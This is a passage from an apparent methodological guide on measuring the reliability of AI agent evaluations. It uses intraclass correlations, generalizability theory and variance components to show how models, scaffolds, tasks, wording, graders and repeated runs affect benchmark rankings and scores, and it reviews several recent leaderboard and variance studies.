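Koo and Li also advise applying the labels to the confidence interval, not to the estimate alone. The standard method gives the shop a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.76, which ranges from poor to good. This interval is only approximate here because the method assumes normally distributed scores. Ten requests are too few to classify the agent under any of these schemes, even with a hundred runs in total.

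### Reporting the noise as well

Testers can avoid most of these misunderstandings by reporting the within-task variance next to the ICC, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. Hedge and colleagues report the square root of this variance, the standard error of measurement, which is in the same units as the score. The standard error is √0.112, or about 0.335, for one run of the shop's agent and 0.335/√10, or about 0.106, for a ten-run success rate.

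From the second figure, the shop can estimate that the difference between two requests' success rates has a standard error of about 0.106 × √2 = 0.15. Request 5 succeeded nine times and request 7 succeeded seven times, a gap of 0.20, so the shop can't tell whether request 7 is harder. Request 10 succeeded once and is clearly harder than either. The noise differs between requests, so this pooled error is adequate only for a rough comparison.

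The standard error of measurement is even more useful for quantities such as cost. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) studied how many tokens AI agents use to review and fix proposed software changes. They processed 465 changes once with each of three models. To check whether one run was enough, they ran 27 of the changes a total of three times per model, at temperature 0. They analysed the logarithm of the token count, so the error can be expressed as a percentage.

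| Model | Variance between changes | Variance between runs | Single-run ICC | One standard error above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.939 | 0.052 | 0.948 | 26% more tokens |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.713 | 0.313 | 0.695 | 75% more tokens |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.390 | 0.095 | 0.962 | 36% more tokens |

Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest ICC, although its run-to-run variance is nearly twice DeepSeek's. Claude's costs differ so much between changes that the noise hardly affects how the changes rank. A researcher who wants to know which changes are expensive to review could therefore use a single run of either model. A company trying to predict the bill for one review would find DeepSeek's token count more consistent. For Qwen, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that averaging three runs would raise the reliability from 0.695 to 0.87.

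The within-task variance is also an imperfect measure of consistency because, like outcome consistency, it depends on the success rate. Dividing it by M(1 − M), its largest possible value at that success rate, would remove this effect, but the result is 1 − ICC, which depends on the spread of difficulty. Testers therefore need at least two numbers. For example, the shop could report a success rate of 73%, a within-task variance of 0.112 and a one-way, single-run ICC of 0.46 with its interval, based on ten runs of each of ten requests.

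## Separating sources of variation with generalizability theory

The intraclass correlation splits the variance in results into differences between tasks and everything else. That is enough when one agent repeats ten requests under fixed conditions. But suppose the shop is choosing between agents from several suppliers, customers word their requests differently, and a language model grades some of the runs. An agent may then score badly because it is worse than the others, or because of the choice of requests, the wording, a strict grader or chance. A single error term combines the last four, so the shop can't tell whether it needs more requests, wordings, graders or runs.

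A single error term also leads to wrong forecasts. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that all of the error shrinks as a test gets longer. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) describes a test in which students write essays on three topics and the same two raters mark every essay. The reliability is 0.74. If the number of topics doubles, Spearman-Brown predicts 0.85, but the correct figure is 0.82. The raters disagree about which students write best, and adding topics without adding raters doesn't average out that disagreement.

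Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates each source of variation separately. A 1989 article by Shavelson, Webb and Rowley is a readable introduction, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook covers the mathematics in more depth.

### Objects, facets and universes

The object of measurement is what the scores are meant to distinguish, which for this shop is the agents. The facets are the features of the test that could have been different, such as the tasks, runs, wordings and graders.

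Cronbach and colleagues began by observing that people who use a score rarely care which questions, examiner or day produced it. The shop, for example, would have accepted other test requests of the same kind and other competent graders. All the conditions it would have accepted make up the *universe of generalization*, and an agent's average score over that universe is its *universe score*, which replaces the true score of classical theory. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, explain that the name was changed because different users may have different universes in mind. An agent can have one universe score for refund requests in English and another for all the requests the shop receives.

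A facet is *random* if the conditions in the test stand for a larger set, and *fixed* if the claim covers only the conditions tested. Properly random samples are rare, and *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) admits that most studies of soldiers' performance don't sample tasks, occasions or observers at random. Researchers can still treat a facet as random if other conditions could have served equally well. Most benchmarks depend on the same assumption about their tasks.

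Two facets are *crossed* if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other. For example, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) analyzes ratings that 16 language models gave to transcripts of school lessons, with transcripts, aspects of teaching, models and prompts all crossed. Runs, by contrast, are *nested* in agent-task pairs, because each run belongs to only one pair.

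A generalizability study, or G study, first estimates how much variance comes from each source. A decision study, or D study, then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs, usually without new runs. Cronbach and colleagues recommended crossing the facets in the G study, because nesting makes some sources impossible to separate. The later test can be simpler and take fewer resources.

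### Agents, tasks and runs

In the simplest useful design for comparing agents, every agent attempts every task several times. The result of one run is then

X = overall average + agent effect + task effect + agent-by-task effect + run effect

and the variance of X is the sum of the variances of the four effects, which are called variance components. Suppose a G study gives the shop these invented values:

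| Source | Variance | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.010 | Some agents are better on average |
| Task | 0.080 | Some tasks are harder for every agent |
| Agent-by-task | 0.030 | Particular agents are unusually good or bad at particular tasks |
| Run | 0.100 | The same agent gets different results on the same task |

The standard deviation of the agents' universe scores is √0.010 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, and a difference of that size would matter a great deal to the shop. But differences between agents make up less than 5% of the total variance of 0.220, so a single run of a single task is almost no help in judging which agent is better.

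Averaging over more conditions divides each component by the number of conditions averaged. With n tasks and m runs per task, the shop can calculate two coefficients:

relative coefficient = agent / (agent + agent-by-task/n + run/(nm))

absolute coefficient = agent / (agent + task/n + agent-by-task/n + run/(nm))

The relative coefficient describes how well the test ranks the agents. The absolute coefficient applies when the score itself matters, for example if a contract requires a success rate of 80%. Shavelson compares this to a written driving test, where each candidate passes or fails regardless of how the others did. Psychometricians usually write the relative coefficient as Eρ² and the absolute one as Φ.

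With 50 tasks and one run of each, the agent-by-task component contributes 0.030/50 = 0.0006 to the error variance and the run component contributes 0.100/50 = 0.0020. The relative coefficient is 0.010/0.0126 = 0.79. The absolute coefficient also counts task difficulty as error, which adds 0.080/50 = 0.0016 and lowers the coefficient to 0.010/0.0142 = 0.70. The last column of the next table is the square root of the total absolute error variance.

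| Design | Runs per agent | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient | Standard error of an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 50 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 6.5 points |
| 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 250 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 5.1 points |
| 250 tasks, 1 run each | 250 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 2.9 points |

Adding tasks reduces every part of the error, while repeating runs reduces only the run noise. Running each task five times therefore improves the ranking a good deal but the score only a little. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter report in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* that reliably measuring people's performance also takes many tasks, both for pupils' achievement in mathematics and science and for soldiers' job performance.

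#### Why task difficulty drops out of the ranking

If every agent attempts the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers all their scores by the same amount. This task effect cancels when the shop subtracts one agent's score from another's, so it can't change the ranking, but it can still push a good agent below the 80% in its contract. The agent-by-task effect doesn't cancel, because a set of tasks that happens to suit one agent gives it an advantage over the others.

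Differences in task difficulty cancel out of a ranking only if all the agents attempt the same tasks. In a live trial where each agent serves its own customers, one agent may get harder requests. Tasks are then nested in agents, and the absolute coefficient gives the reliability of even the ranking. A leaderboard has a milder form of this problem if some agents have skipped some tasks.

#### What a single run per task can't show

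When each agent runs each task only once, every result combines an agent-by-task effect with a run effect, so the G study can estimate only the sum of their variances, 0.130.

The sum is enough to predict the effect of adding tasks, because more tasks reduce both parts in the same proportion. For 250 tasks with one run each, the relative coefficient is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.130/250) = 0.95, as before. But the sum can't predict the effect of adding runs, which reduces only the run noise. With five runs of 50 tasks, the coefficient would be 0.95 if all of the 0.130 were run noise, but would stay at 0.79 if it were all agent-by-task variance. The correct value is 0.91, and calculating it requires at least two runs of some tasks.

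Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with wording in *Brittlebench*. They altered benchmark questions without changing the meaning, for example by adding typos, and found that these changes could account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. But they ran each version only once, so this share also includes random variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of wording alone.

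#### If the claim covers only the tasks tested

The coefficients above treat the tasks as random. If the shop cares only about these 50 tasks, the task facet is fixed. An agent's particular strengths on the 50 tasks are then part of what the shop wants to measure, so the agent-by-task variance moves from the error to the universe-score variance. With five runs of each task, the coefficient becomes

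(0.010 + 0.0006) / (0.010 + 0.0006 + 0.0004) = 0.96

for both rankings and scores, because the difficulty of the tasks is no longer a matter of chance. The test is the same as before, and the coefficient is higher only because the claim is narrower. A benchmark that reports the higher figure should not use it to support claims about other tasks.

Averaging over a fixed facet can also hide important differences. Shavelson suggests analysing each condition separately if people rank differently under different conditions, and gives daytime and night-time performance as a possible example. If some of the shop's agents are good at refunds and others at redirecting orders, separate rankings will be more useful than a combined one.

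### Adding scaffolds

So far, the object of measurement has been the complete agent. A team that plans to build its own scaffold wants to know which model is best. A model's advantage in someone else's scaffold helps that team only if it carries over to their own.

Suppose the agent variance of 0.010 consists of 0.006 from the models, 0.002 from the scaffolds and 0.002 from combinations that work unusually well or badly together. Suppose also that the agent-by-task variance of 0.030 divides equally into model-by-task, scaffold-by-task and three-way effects of 0.010 each. If every model runs in the same s scaffolds on the same n tasks, with one run of each combination, the relative coefficient for models is

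model / (model + model-by-scaffold/s + model-by-task/n + (three-way + run)/(ns))

This is essentially the formula that Hardy and colleagues use for agent leaderboards. As the number of tasks grows, every term divided by n disappears, but the model-by-scaffold term remains. The coefficient can therefore never exceed

model / (model + model-by-scaffold/s)

With one scaffold, this ceiling is 0.006/0.008 = 0.75. A larger benchmark would measure more precisely how well each model works in that scaffold, which is not what the shop wants to know. The designs in the next table all use 250 runs per model.

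| Design, 1 run of each combination | Relative coefficient for models | Ceiling with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 scaffold, 250 tasks | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 2 scaffolds, 125 tasks | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 5 scaffolds, 50 tasks | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Two scaffolds with half as many tasks do better than one scaffold with any number of tasks. In practice, the choice also depends on how much work each scaffold takes to set up, which the table does not include.

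Companies often submit their model to a leaderboard in their own scaffold. Scaffolds are then nested in models, so a good scaffold raises only one model's score. The ceiling on the coefficient for ranking models falls to 0.006/0.010 = 0.60. With 250 tasks and one run of each, the same scores give a coefficient of 0.95 if the shop wants to rank the agents and 0.57 if it wants to rank the models. Hardy and colleagues found large gaps of this kind on real leaderboards.

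### Adding graders

Graders can also be a facet. In another of Shavelson's examples, with invented data, soldiers load and unload a revolver while observers mark each step as right or wrong. All the error in the ranking involves disagreement between observers, and the relative coefficient is 0.12 with one observer and 0.36 with four. Shavelson also suggests training the observers better and not having them run the test while scoring it, because lapses of attention may cause some of the disagreement.

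Language models disagree as well. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of companies' calls with investors on 13 measures, such as how positive the managers sounded. On average, differences between transcripts that the models agreed about accounted for 34% of the variance in scores. Some models scored consistently higher than others, which accounted for 33%, and the remaining 32% came from disagreements over particular transcripts.

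A generous model raises every transcript's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Based on the average shares, a single model would have a relative coefficient of about 34/(34 + 32) = 0.52 but an absolute coefficient of only 0.34. When Boustanifar and Mansouri averaged all seven models, the relative coefficient reached 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures, while the absolute coefficient did so on only five. So if the shop uses a language model as a grader, it can be more confident in that grader's comparison of two agents than in its judgment of whether either meets a fixed standard.

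The models disagreed even when given a precise rule. For one measure, they had to count specific details, such as names and dates, and divide by the length of the text. Only 4% of the variance in this measure reflected agreement between the models about how the transcripts differed. This suggests that code is a better choice than a model for checking anything a program can count.

### Estimating the components

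If every agent attempts every task the same number of times, the shop can calculate the components from mean squares, as with the intraclass correlation. The next table shows the mean squares the shop would expect if the components above were correct, assuming 10 agents that each attempt 50 tasks 5 times, for 2,500 runs in total.

| Source | Expected mean square | Value | Component | Standard error |
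|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | run + 5 × agent-by-task + 250 × agent | 2.750 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Task | run + 5 × agent-by-task + 50 × task | 4.250 | 0.080 | 0.017 |
| Agent-by-task | run + 5 × agent-by-task | 0.250 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Run | run | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.003 |

The shop calculates the variance components from the bottom row up. The run mean square, 0.100, directly estimates the run component. The agent-by-task component is (0.250 − 0.100)/5 = 0.030, and the agent component is (2.750 − 0.250)/250 = 0.010.

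#### Unstable and negative estimates

The agent component matters most for the ranking, and it has the largest standard error relative to its size. Shavelson and Webb call such instability the Achilles heel of the theory. The standard errors in the table come from a formula they give, in which a mean square with few degrees of freedom is very uncertain. Ten agents provide only nine degrees of freedom, however many times each one runs. If the agent variance were one standard error lower or higher, the relative coefficient for 50 tasks and five runs would be 0.83 or 0.94 instead of 0.91. With three agents, the standard error would be 0.011, larger than the component itself. As with the standard error of the ICC, these figures are only a rough guide for pass-or-fail results.

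As with the ICC, an estimated variance component can be negative, although a true variance can't. If all the agents were equally good, the estimated agent component would be negative about half the time. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative estimate with zero and using the zero in later calculations. Shavelson and Webb point out that this biases the estimates. A zero obtained this way also doesn't show that the agents are equally good.

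A negative estimate sometimes means the model is wrong. If the reset is incomplete and one run uses up a discount code that the next run needs, successes and failures will tend to alternate. Runs of the same task will then differ more than independent runs would, and the agent-by-task estimate can fall below zero.

#### Mixed models and Bayesian estimates

The formulas in the table don't work when results are missing for some combinations of agent and task, as on most leaderboards. In that case, testers can fit a mixed model, which treats the agent, task and other effects as random draws and finds the variances that best fit the available results. Standard mixed-model software doesn't return negative variances, but it often returns exactly zero instead.

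A Bayesian mixed model starts from a prior for each variance and produces a range of plausible values, all positive. Hardy and colleagues calculate the reliability coefficient for each of thousands of draws from this range, so the coefficient reflects the uncertainty in the variances. Their largest model, for 29,923 results, took about five and a half hours to run on an Apple M1 Max.

The estimated sources of variation can depend heavily on the statistical method. On USACO, a set of 307 programming-competition problems, Hardy and colleagues had data for only 14 of the 26 possible combinations of 13 models and two scaffolds. The scaffold's estimated share of the variance was 7% with an ordinary linear mixed model and 47% with its Bayesian version. With statistical models designed for pass-or-fail results, it was 0% with the standard method and 9% with the Bayesian one. None of these estimates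 deserves much trust, because two scaffolds provide very little information about how much scaffolds vary in general.

A Bayesian analysis produces an estimate even when the data contain no relevant information. If every AI model ran in a different scaffold, the results could not separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, and the split would come entirely from the prior. Testers can check for this by changing the prior and seeing whether the estimate changes. They can avoid the problem by running a few models in several scaffolds.

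#### The logit scale

The equation for X adds effects on the probability of success, which can produce impossible values. If a task has an average success rate of 95% and an agent is 10 percentage points better than average, the sum is 105%. Logit models avoid this by adding effects on the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can be any number.

The change of scale also changes what counts as an agent-by-task effect. Suppose one agent succeeds 50% of the time on a medium task and 95% on an easy one. A second agent, whose log-odds of success are higher by 1 on both tasks, succeeds 73% and 98% of the time. Its lead shrinks from 23 percentage points to 3, which looks like an agent-by-task effect on the probability scale, but on the logit scale the lead is the same on both tasks and the effect is zero. Some of the agent-by-task variance in a linear analysis may therefore arise only because success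 rates can't exceed 100%.

A logit model fixes the run component at π²/3, or about 3.29, the variance of the standard logistic distribution, rather than estimating it from the data. An agent that repeats its results more often therefore has the same run component, but its tasks have more extreme log-odds of passing, because it nearly always passes some and nearly always fails others.

Shares of variance on the two scales are therefore not comparable. On SciCode, a set of research programming problems where every model in the study scored below 10%, Hardy and colleagues attribute 24% of the variance to tasks when they use a linear model and 77% when they use a logit model. They recommend the logit scale for rankings based on sparse data with many very low scores. They use the original scale for absolute coefficients, since a contract that requires an 80% success rate specifies a probability,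 not log-odds.

### When the question is one agent's consistency

When the shop is ranking agents, run-to-run variation is only a source of error. Once it has chosen an agent, it may want to know how often a repeated request will end the same way, and then it needs to measure the run component. For a typical agent in the example, two runs of the same task end the same way 80% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.100), and the outcome consistency is 0.60.

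If the shop wants to know which tasks are hard for this agent, the tasks become the object of measurement. The agent-by-task variance then counts as real variation between tasks, because a task that is hard only for this agent is still hard for it. The between-task variance is 0.080 + 0.030 = 0.110, and the one-way ICC is 0.110/0.210 = 0.52.

The best design also changes. Of the three designs for comparing agents, 250 tasks with one run each gave the most reliable ranking, but it provides no direct evidence about consistency because no task is repeated. Running 125 tasks twice each is a compromise. It lowers the relative and absolute coefficients only slightly, to 0.94 and 0.89, and lets the shop estimate how often two runs of a task disagree, with a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points for each agent.

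The shop should make this estimate separately for each agent, since the run component of 0.100 is an average over all of them. One agent could have a run variance of 0.05 and another 0.15, in which case two runs on the same task would agree 90% of the time for the first agent and 70% for the second. To rank agents by consistency, the shop can score each task by whether two runs agreed and do a new G study with those scores. It can't reuse the components for success rates, because agents that differ a lot in how often they succeed may differ little in how often their runs agree.

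The shop also has to decide which conditions its agent should be consistent across. The 80% figure applies to runs with the same wording. If different wordings of the same request add a variance of 0.020 to the agent's chance of success, two customers who describe the same problem in different words will get the same outcome only 76% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.120).

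## What variance studies of agents have found

Few studies have split the variance in agents' results among several sources, and each varied or repeated something different. The largest, by Hardy and colleagues, uses 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a set of nine benchmarks that Princeton researchers maintain. The runs cover 54 models (counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two) and 13 scaffolds, but almost none are repeated.

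The data have large gaps. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, and only nine models appear on all nine benchmarks.

### Ranking agents and ranking models

| Benchmark (tasks) | Ranking complete agents | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (45) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench airline (50) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
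| USACO (307) | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| AssistantBench (33) | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web (300) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Across all nine benchmarks, reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete agents, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models inside them. Averaging over dozens of tasks removes most of the error in ranking complete agents. It does not remove the interactions between model and scaffold, which count as error when ranking models.

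On CORE-Bench Hard, lasting differences between models account for about 11% of the variance, and model-by-scaffold effects for less than 2%. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, lasting differences between models account for about 1%, and model-by-scaffold effects for about 3%. A model that does well on these tasks in one scaffold may therefore do badly in another.

Hardy and colleagues say the limits in the last column reflect the scaffolds that each benchmark has. But their published variance shares roughly reproduce these limits only if the formula uses a single scaffold. Averaging over two scaffolds would raise the limit from 0.67 to 0.80 for τ-bench and from 0.15 to 0.27 for Online-Mind2Web. The low figures therefore seem to describe a ranking from one scaffold, which is what most leaderboard readers see.

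The study also estimates how closely results for the models agree between two scaffolds run on the same tasks. This agreement coefficient ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The wide intervals show that the estimates are imprecise. The coefficient also adds little evidence beyond the model-ranking figures, because the two formulas are almost the same. They differ only in that the agreement coefficient counts the model-by-task term as real variation, and that term is tiny when there are many tasks.

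Scaffolds also affect which tasks an agent solves. The analysis gives an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. A developer could switch scaffolds and get the same overall score, but with the agent now failing different tasks.

### A controlled comparison of models and scaffolds

On a leaderboard, different teams build the scaffolds and choose which models to test in them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, avoided this problem by testing three models in each of three scaffolds of their own, running each combination twice on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold never retries a failed tool call. The improved one retries and condenses the agent's history, and the full one also checks each step and can return to an earlier state.

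| Success rate | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance between scaffolds for a given model averaged 18.48 squared percentage points, 7.8 times the average variance between models in a given scaffold (2.37). Both figures include the model-by-scaffold interaction. Separately, the three components are about 16.7 for scaffolds, 0.6 for models and 1.8 for the interaction.

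The ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. They picked models that were almost tied on a coding leaderboard and designed the scaffolds to differ. Comparing a strong and a weak model in two similar scaffolds could easily give the opposite result. The researchers therefore limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability, and they don't present 7.8 as a general figure.

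They also report that a pair of models changed order in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Six is the maximum with three scaffolds, because for each pair of models at most one scaffold can disagree with the other two, which counts as two reversals. For GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, the disagreement depends on a difference of one run on the improved scaffold, where Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 118 of 200 runs and GPT-5.4 in 117.

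The run noise in this experiment is puzzlingly low. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one percentage point overall. In the ten-run coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 had a similar success rate and a standard deviation of 1.1 points over 500 tasks. That corresponds to about 2.5 points over 100 tasks, so two runs would typically differ by about 3.5 points, and all nine pairs would be very unlikely to agree within one point. If the true noise were that large, it would produce a variance of about 2 between three equally good models. Most of the reported model variance could then be luck, but the differences between the minimal and full scaffolds would still be too large to explain that way.

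### More tasks or more benchmarks

Adding unlimited similar tasks to each benchmark would raise the reliability of Hardy and colleagues' model rankings by at most 0.097. The largest gain would be on the airline part of τ-bench, while the gain on USACO, which already has 307 tasks, would be 0.002. Even then, reliability would exceed 0.75 only on CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode.

Adding benchmarks helps more if the aim is to rank models across many kinds of work, because a model's advantage on one benchmark then counts as error and averages out over several. The next table shows the main variances from the combined analysis of all nine benchmarks, on the log-odds scale, and how much of each remains with 450 tasks in total and one scaffold.

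| Source | Variance | Left with one benchmark | Left with nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Model-by-benchmark | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Model-by-scaffold | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Model-by-benchmark-by-scaffold | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Model-by-task, plus residual | 4.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The coefficient is the model variance divided by the column total, or 0.61/1.32 = 0.46 for one benchmark and 0.61/0.81 = 0.75 for nine. Hardy and colleagues use the full range of plausible variances instead of these averages and report 0.44 and 0.75. With nine benchmarks, the largest remaining source of error is the use of only one scaffold. By the same calculation, running half as many tasks in two scaffolds would raise the coefficient to about 0.83.

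The quality of the benchmarks also matters. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered reliability more than removing any other benchmark, because it separates the models unusually well. Adding a benchmark that nearly every model fails would help much less.

Running the full leaderboard costs more than $47,000. The study estimates that using only 14 tasks per benchmark would cost about $8,100 and give a reliability of about 0.71. But using fewer tasks can change which model ranks first. In repeated random draws of 15 tasks per benchmark, the leading model matched the leader in the full data only 83% of the time.

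As a check, Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks with results for nine models and four scaffolds. Spreading tasks over several benchmarks also helped there. This support is fairly weak because they could use only benchmarks with at least three tasks, and reliability fell when they required four or five.

The estimates of model ability also agreed better with rankings on four other benchmarks than simple average scores did. With only 6 to 20 models per benchmark, the difference could be due to chance.

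### Rankings and scores

Hardy and colleagues also calculated absolute coefficients for the models' scores. These coefficients count differences between scaffolds and in task difficulty as error. They are consistently lower than the ranking coefficients, and on several benchmarks they stay close to zero even as the number of tasks grows. The researchers conclude that this leaderboard can't support claims about a model's absolute score.

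Zhang and colleagues note that on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in one of the leaderboard's scaffolds and 34% in the other. Using Bayesian estimation, Hardy and colleagues attribute about 65% of the variance to scaffolds and 3% to models. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, those shares imply an absolute coefficient of about 0.04 for models. An ordinary mixed-effects model gives about 0.16, which is still very low.

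This problem mostly disappears for complete agents, because the test measures the scaffold along with the model. On the same benchmark, both sets of estimates imply an absolute coefficient above 0.95. The same score is therefore much more useful for judging an agent a company plans to buy than for judging the underlying model.

### Noise between runs

The leaderboard study provides limited evidence about consistency because the same model rarely attempted the same task in the same scaffold more than once. Run-to-run noise is therefore largely mixed with effects specific to one combination of task, model and scaffold.

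This doesn't harm the rankings, but the study can't be used to predict how much repeated runs would help, or how often an agent would get the same result twice. Hardy and colleagues added a separate effect for each combination, and the reliability estimates barely changed. But with only one observation per combination, the model can't separate that effect from ordinary run noise. They recommend including the effect in studies that repeat runs.

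*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15 models $80,000 to run a simulated export business for 30 days and scored it on its final net worth. Each model played the same simulated market ten times in the same scaffold, so the study has repeated runs but almost no variety in task or setup.

Differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35.2% of the variation in scores. After correcting for the run noise left in the models' averages, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.626 for a single run. Averaging five runs raises reliability to 0.893, and averaging ten raises it to 0.944.

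The researchers also split the ten runs at random into two groups of five, many times, and ranked the models using each group. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.898, and the top three models were the same in both groups in 98.7% of the splits.

These coefficients are high mainly because the models differ so widely, with average results from $20,856 to $188,488. The models in fifth to ninth place averaged between about $89,000 and $117,000, and for those five alone, the published averages and standard deviations imply a ten-run reliability of about 0.12. The order at the top is also uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about $20,000 more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the standard error of that difference is about $26,000.

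The models also differed widely in consistency, which the overall figure doesn't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average but also the largest standard deviation, at $66,641, and it lost money in one run. GPT-5.5 averaged $117,481 with a standard deviation of $18,816 and never lost money. An owner who couldn't survive a bad month might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5.

These findings apply to one simulated market. A model may have done well because its usual behavior suited that market's prices and events, and more runs there would repeat the advantage. Pan and colleagues say that testing this would require running the models in several markets.

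### Wording as a source of variance

Romanou and colleagues varied the wording of benchmark questions. They tested models without tools or a scaffold, so their results apply to agents only by analogy. For each model, they split the variance into differences between questions and differences between wordings of the same question. Their "brittleness" score is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between wordings, which is roughly 1 minus an ICC calculated across wordings instead of runs.

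The score was about one half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Like an ICC, the score depends on the spread of difficulty, but it also depends on which wordings the researchers included. Their standard setting for typos gives each word a 50% chance of an error, far more errors than most customers would make. Among word-level changes, such as typos or missing words, the most harmful cut Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the most harmful paraphrase cut it by only 0.4.

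Because each version ran only once, the score also includes run noise, which the researchers could measure by running the original wording several times.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

| Study | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues | Models, scaffolds, benchmarks and tasks | Run noise from effects of one task, model and scaffold together |
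| Pan and colleagues | Differences between models from run noise, in one market | A model's general ability from its fit with that market and scaffold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models, scaffolds and their interaction, on 100 tasks | Typical differences between models or scaffolds from the effect of choosing these three of each |
| Romanou and colleagues | Differences between questions from differences within a question | The effect of wording from run noise |

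It is tempting to conclude from these studies that runs account for 35% of the variance in agents' results, wording for 50%, and scaffolds for eight times as much as models. But each percentage has a different total underneath it. The invented variances used earlier to illustrate generalizability theory were 0.010 for agents, 0.080 for tasks, 0.030 for agent-by-task effects and 0.100 for runs. The same run noise can then make up very different shares of the total:

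| Scores compared | Variance included | Share due to runs |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents on many tasks, one result at a time | All four sources | 45% |
| One agent on many tasks | Task, agent-by-task and run | 48% |
| Several agents on one task | Agent, agent-by-task and run | 71% |
| Several agents' averages over the same 50 tasks | Agent, plus 1/50 of agent-by-task and run | 16% |

Romanou and colleagues' design resembles the second row, but uses different wordings instead of repeated runs. Pan and colleagues' design resembles the third row, and Zhang and colleagues compare averages, as in the fourth. An agent with the same behavioral tendencies would get a different percentage in each study.

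The statistical method can affect the results as much as the study design. Hardy and colleagues analysed their 29,923 runs in five ways, and the share of variance left to run noise and unexplained effects ranged from 17% to 46%. The lowest figure comes from a logit model, which fixes the residual variance in advance, and the highest from an ordinary linear model. A team can't use any of these percentages to estimate how noisy its own agent is, and has to repeat its own tasks to find out.

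## Choosing how many tasks and runs to use

A team that can pay for 100 runs could run 100 tasks once each, ten tasks ten times each, or something in between. The best split depends on what the team wants to learn. Repeating a task shows how consistently the agent handles it, while adding a new task shows more about how the agent might perform on other work.

### The variance of a mean score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the statistics of choosing how many questions and runs to use when testing language models. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. A score is then uncertain both because the test could have included different questions and because the model could have answered the same questions differently.

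As in the calculation of the ICC, the variance of the tasks' observed success rates is the between-task variance plus the within-task variance divided by m, the number of runs per task. Averaging over n independent tasks divides this total by n:

Var(mean score) = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (nm)

More tasks reduce both terms, while more runs per task reduce only the second.

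For the shop's ten requests, the between-task variance is 0.096 and the within-task variance is 0.112. With ten runs of each request, the variance of the mean is 0.0096 + 0.0011 = 0.0107, and nearly 90% of it comes from the choice of requests. The standard error is 0.103, so the agent's 73% success rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points as an estimate for requests of this kind. The shop can get the same standard error more simply by dividing the standard deviation of the ten observed success rates by √10, because those rates already contain the run noise.

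If the claim covers only these ten requests, the between-task term disappears and the standard error is √0.0011, or 0.034. A common mistake is to treat the 100 runs as 100 separate requests, which gives √(0.73 × 0.27/100) = 0.044. That is less than half the correct value for the wider population and too large for the ten requests.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the population of similar questions "generalized accuracy." A published error bar is hard to interpret unless it is labeled with one of these terms or an equivalent.

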